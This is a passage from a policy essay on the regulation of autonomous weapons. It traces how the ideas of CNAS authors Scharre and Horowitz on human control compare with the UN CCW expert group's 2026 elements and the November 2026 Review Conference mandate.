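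The Chair's summary is less exact than the primer about the decision to use force. He said that control and human judgment must ensure compliance with the law, but not that decisions must be informed or conscious. Türkiye stated for the record that the wording should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Horowitz and Scharre could have agreed, since the crews of the defensive systems they describe don't approve each shot.

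The wording on information also appears weaker. Under the primer, the test is whether the operators know enough. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, the Chair told delegates on September 3 that an understanding is "difficult to ensure," so he had changed the draft to require that it be possible to understand the weapon. In his later summary, people must be able to understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. An army could still give an understandable weapon to a crew that doesn't understand it.

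The closest match is on design and testing. The July 2026 draft called for testing in realistic and varied environments and for weapons that identify, select and engage targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) described these requirements as essential to making human control meaningful, which is close to the primer's reason for including design and testing in its definition. The adopted text kept a broad range of measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life. No source shows that the drafters took any of this from CNAS. They had an older model in the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which already called for realistic testing, clear procedures for switching systems on and off, and trained operators.

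The adopted text also deals with weapons that change their own missions, a problem the primer doesn't discuss separately. Under the December 2025 draft, a weapon's mission parameters should not change "significantly" without human intervention. Türkiye's last-day statement suggests that a clause of this kind survived, because Türkiye insisted that the clause still allows a weapon to act by itself within limits a human has already authorized.

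Shortly before the adoption, the Chair gave a partial answer to the question of which attack is meant. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that "a specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that picks its targets from a category is still an autonomous weapon. This is almost the same distinction that Scharre and Horowitz drew in 2015 between the HARM and the Harpy. It helps identify the weapons that need rules, but it doesn't establish how often a human has to make a new decision about one of them.

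The ICRC had wanted firmer limits, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its argument for that rule applies directly to loitering munitions. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it, whereas a tank remains a military object. Earlier drafts included the restriction, but the July draft did not. The restriction would have limited which weapons an army may send out to search more than the three components did, though it would not have protected civilians living next to a military radar.

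The disagreement over existing law and new principles also came back. Acheson reported that in the December 2025 draft the Chair had moved the control phrase from the part about existing law to the part about obligations specific to autonomous weapons. This looked like a step toward the maximalists, but Türkiye accepted the final text on the understanding that its references to control set no new legal standards. Russia called human control important and said that states should decide its form for themselves. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced large changes and deletions at the last minute. The Spanish journalist Emilia G. Morales took a similar view in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (2026), writing that the UN had defined the weapons but diluted the control over them.

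The adopted wording is not yet binding, and the Review Conference in November left the legal status of a future instrument open, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Humanitarian groups still use the older phrase. The ICRC's statement that month, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urged states to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force."

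### The American alternative

The Pentagon's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment," dates from its 2012 directive. Judgment is easier to reconcile with autonomy than control is, because a commander who decides carefully to launch a weapon has exercised judgment even if nobody can influence the weapon afterwards. The phrase also doesn't specify a level, because what is appropriate for a missile battery may not be for a drone over a city.

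Horowitz joined the Pentagon in 2022 to direct its office for emerging capabilities policy, and later became a deputy assistant secretary of defense. His office led the revision of Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in January 2023. The revision kept the phrase about human judgment and still banned no category of weapon. It added the department's ethical principles for AI and a working group to advise the officials who review proposed weapons. It also extended the exemptions from senior review to supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles, not just crewed ones.

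That version was still in force in May 2025, when Horowitz, by then back at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote about it for the defense website War on the Rocks. He called it a myth that American policy requires a human in the loop. The policy requires appropriate human judgment, and a weapon can meet that standard without a person approving each target. This is much less than most people imagine when they hear that humans will stay in control, but it is consistent with the 2015 primer, which had accepted defensive systems on the same terms.

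*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher on military AI, gives a reason to doubt that a human in the loop is always much protection. In their experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, not trained crews, so the result doesn't show how soldiers would behave. But it suggests that a short introduction to AI could make an operator more likely to approve an attack just because the system recommends it.

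## Expectations of a treaty and the record of the talks to November 2026

In 2014 and 2015 the CNAS authors advised governments to keep talking about autonomous weapons and to learn more about them before deciding whether to ban any. They asked for a renewed mandate, more technical discussion and a closer look at strategic stability, here meaning whether the weapons would make a crisis between rivals harder to control. They wrote that a ban before states understood the technology better would put "the cart before the horse." Their advice did not include an estimate of how likely a treaty was.

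### Scharre's estimate in 2017

In November 2017, the week the GGE first met, Scharre wrote in the Defense One article *We're Losing Our Chance to Regulate Killer Robots* that "at this stage" a legally binding treaty was "almost inconceivable." Nineteen countries had said they would back a ban, and any one of the other 105 could veto it.

He also gave reasons that would apply in any forum. The technology was already everywhere, and a reasonably competent programmer could build a crude killer robot in a garage. Armies would want machines that react faster than people and that work where radio doesn't, such as undersea. It was unclear whether the weapons would be more dangerous to civilians than human soldiers are. He thought the hardest problem was that autonomy advances in small steps, so there might be no clear point at which a ban should begin.

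Scharre wanted states to work out what role people should keep in decisions to kill, rather than agree on a ban. In 2016 they had agreed to go on discussing "appropriate human involvement with regard to lethal force," a compromise phrase that nobody had defined. He thought it was worth building on because a computer could tell that a man was holding a gun, but not whether the man was an insurgent or a farmer defending his property. He thought that even if computers improved, people might still want a human to decide some things, such as how many civilian deaths are acceptable for a military objective.

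Scharre was impatient with the diplomats, who had held no substantive meeting on the subject for a year and a half. In that time, a program that had beaten a champion at the board game Go had lost 100 straight games to a successor that taught itself in three days. He nevertheless called the CCW the best forum available and told countries to move faster. That is hard to reconcile with his point about the veto. The CCW is the best forum only if the aim is something less than a treaty, or if a treaty without the main military powers is worth little.

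### The landmine comparison

The same month, in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (2017), Horowitz and Julia Macdonald, a scholar of international relations at the University of Denver, compared the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with the campaign behind the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. Drawing on earlier research, they attributed the landmine campaign's success to strong leadership, publicity, arguments grounded in the laws of war, and access to governments at UN meetings. The landmine campaign had grown from six organizations in 1992 to 600 by 1996. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had copied much of its method, shared some of its leaders, and had 64 member organizations in 28 countries.

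They expected a ban on autonomous weapons to be harder all the same, for three reasons:

- Everyone knew what a landmine was, but states disagreed about what an autonomous weapon was.
- Landmines had maimed civilians around the world, and the photographs and statistics shamed governments into acting. Autonomous weapons had no known victims.
- By the 1990s major armies could mostly do without mines. Autonomous weapons might prove very useful, and a country without them could be at a disadvantage against one that had them. Horowitz and Macdonald called this potentially the most important difference.

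"Harder" is a cautious forecast, since almost any outcome short of a quick treaty would fit it. The reasons given for it are more informative. On the first, they noted that states had agreed to ban landmines before settling on a definition, but doubted that this could work for a category as broad as autonomous weapons.

Human Rights Watch drew the opposite lesson from history in *It’s Time For a Binding, Absolute Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, also from November 2017. It said that precedent showed a ban was "achievable and effective," and that states should look elsewhere without delay if the CCW could not produce one. It also argued that a ban would stigmatize the weapons and so influence countries that never joined. Some governments thought it was enough for each army to review the legality of its new weapons. Human Rights Watch replied that few governments conduct such reviews, that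 their standards vary, and that none was known to have disclosed a review that rejected a weapon.

The landmine treaty is evidence for both sides. It showed that a majority of countries can make law without the United States, Russia and China, and most countries have joined it. But the stigma against landmines has not been enough to keep every member in the treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving.

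Supporters of a ban could also complain that advice to talk first helps the governments that want no treaty. CNAS never specified how much understanding would be enough, so a government could always say it needed more. But a single objection could have stopped negotiations in 2014 whatever a think tank recommended, and the CNAS authors had wanted the technical discussion the following spring, not over the next decade. The complaint is fairer against governments still making that argument in 2026 than against the people who made it at the start.

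### Ten years of mandates

The Fifth Review Conference created the GGE in December 2016 (United Nations, *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference*, 2016). The group was due to meet in August 2017, but its first session was delayed until November because governments had not paid their dues. France and Germany offered the group a compromise, a political declaration that might lead to a code of conduct. The group's most visible product in its early years was the list of guiding principles that states endorsed in 2019.

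In 2021 the group met three times to look for recommendations that everyone could accept, without much success. The Sixth Review Conference that December was the first good opportunity to start treaty negotiations. Many states wanted a negotiating mandate, but the United States, Russia and India were among those opposed, and the conference did not agree on one. It gave the group two more weeks of meetings, in March and July 2022, according to the United Nations (2022).

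Governments repeated their preferences in those weeks. Digital Watch listed proposals ranging from a binding instrument to no new legal measures. Britain, the United States and four other countries proposed non-binding principles and good practices. France, Germany and five other European states wanted to rule out autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulate the others.

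In November 2023 the parties agreed that the GGE would "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument," without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding. This allowed the group to draft text even though its members disagreed about the text's purpose.

The UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, took up the subject at about the same time, though its resolutions did not bind the CCW. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with American support. Two years later it went further in Resolution 80/57, calling on the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations." This time the United States voted against. In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus opposed the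 resolution, and China abstained.

Russia made even routine CCW meetings difficult. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that the 2024 annual meeting had to proceed informally because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Delegates skipped the general debate and approved the dates for 2026.

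The number of states that wanted to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements still rose, from over 40 at the start of the GGE's session in March 2026 to over 70 by the end of the week, according to the peace organization WILPF. A group of African states accounted for part of the increase. The Campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots (2026), counted 66 parties to the CCW among the supporters.

### The agreed elements

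On September 4, 2026, the GGE adopted its report by consensus. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister, whose country had chaired the group, announced that 128 states had agreed. That is the convention's full membership, but under the consensus rule the figure is little evidence of how many governments liked the text.

*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the fullest account of the text and of what the Review Conference did with it. The text describes the weapons and lists measures for complying with the laws of war. States should use the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, appropriately limit the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area, and be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible. The text also calls for measures against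 biased data and against operators trusting the machine too much.

Most of this would have been familiar to readers of the CNAS papers, and little of it was hard for a major army to accept. The ICRC complained that the group had only restated general principles of existing law because it could not agree on what to prohibit or restrict. A ban on autonomous weapons whose behavior nobody can predict had broad support, but the final text left it out.

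### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on November 16 with at least three plans for what should come next.

The United States had proposed a non-binding document, arguing that states could revise it more easily as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. The United States also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year. They said that states should settle the remaining disagreements in negotiations instead of repeating the same discussion.

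Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees, proposed a draft mandate that fell between them. It allowed two years for a protocol, Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

| Plan | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
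| Seven states | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Final decision | An instrument whose legal form is undecided | 2028 | 10 days a year |

On the first day, a dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the meeting, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026), and Russia blocked the agenda. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

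Løvold described how the wording changed over the last two days. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed all the operative parts of Schialer's proposal, and some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate." On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, though nobody seemed sure what the term meant. It became a plain protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol," and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still had states "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate," and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

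Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of this took place behind closed doors. But the final document is consistent with his account. 日本時事新聞 reported, from the version that the UN's disarmament office posted, that states endorsed the September elements and asked the GGE to draw up an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to explain how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. The group must also consider whether the law needs further development and recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The group will meet next on March 1–5, 2027, and report to the CCW's annual meeting in 2028.

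This mandate goes further than the previous one, since the group is now to write the instrument instead of its elements. The step is small, because any state can still block the text, the recommendation or the protocol itself. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, called it "a significant step forward" in a release quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but also of a glass half full or half empty. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations under way by the end of 2026.

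Support for binding rules had increased roughly fivefold since Scharre counted 19 states, though the comparison is loose because a binding instrument need not be a complete ban. Neither this increase nor agreement on how to describe the weapons led to negotiations. The agreement removed much of the first obstacle that Horowitz and Macdonald had named, but they thought the most important obstacle was the weapons' military value to the states that might build them. That obstacle remained, and the consensus rule gave each of those states a veto.

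Løvold concluded that governments serious about a treaty would have to pursue it elsewhere. They could follow the landmine example, or use the General Assembly, which adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013 after three countries had blocked it at a consensus conference. But a treaty binds only the countries that join it. 日本時事新聞 pointed out that a protocol without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan's weapons but not its neighbors'. In 2024 Japan's government had asked for "effective rules" rather than legally binding ones.

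### What Scharre and Horowitz proposed later

Scharre remained doubtful about a broad ban but became more specific about narrower ones. In *Army of None* he discussed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, "rules of the road" for other autonomous weapons, and a general principle on human judgment in war. The first idea followed from his view in 2016 that fully autonomous weapons had little military value against people, so armies might be willing to give them up.

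In 2022 Paul Scharre and his CNAS colleague Megan Lamberth published *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study of why some past attempts to restrict weapons worked and others failed. They concluded that banning all military uses of AI was probably infeasible but that states might manage to restrict particular uses. Success depended on how states weighed a weapon's military value against its horror, and on practical matters such as whether the rule was clear and whether anyone could verify compliance. Horowitz and Macdonald's three barriers fit this framework.

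By February 2024, when Scharre wrote *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* for the magazine Foreign Affairs, he thought time was running out. He again favored narrow rules over a sweeping ban, and his proposals included a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people and a commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. This was a change from 2015, when the project advised studying the problem first, though his estimate of what the major powers would accept had changed much less.

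Horowitz's later record is harder to interpret because he spoke for the government while at the Pentagon. In February 2023 the United States launched a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, and issued a revised version that November. The non-binding declaration calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses, for rigorous testing and trained personnel, and for the ability to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. The revised version dropped the first version's call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. More than 50 states endorsed the declaration, including Britain, France and Germany, but not Russia or China.

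Horowitz promoted the declaration in public, consistent with his article with Macdonald, which had called continued dialogue essential for agreeing on the proper role of people in decisions to use force. The declaration did not require consensus, but it prohibited no weapons. The September text does not include the ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which Scharre had come to support.
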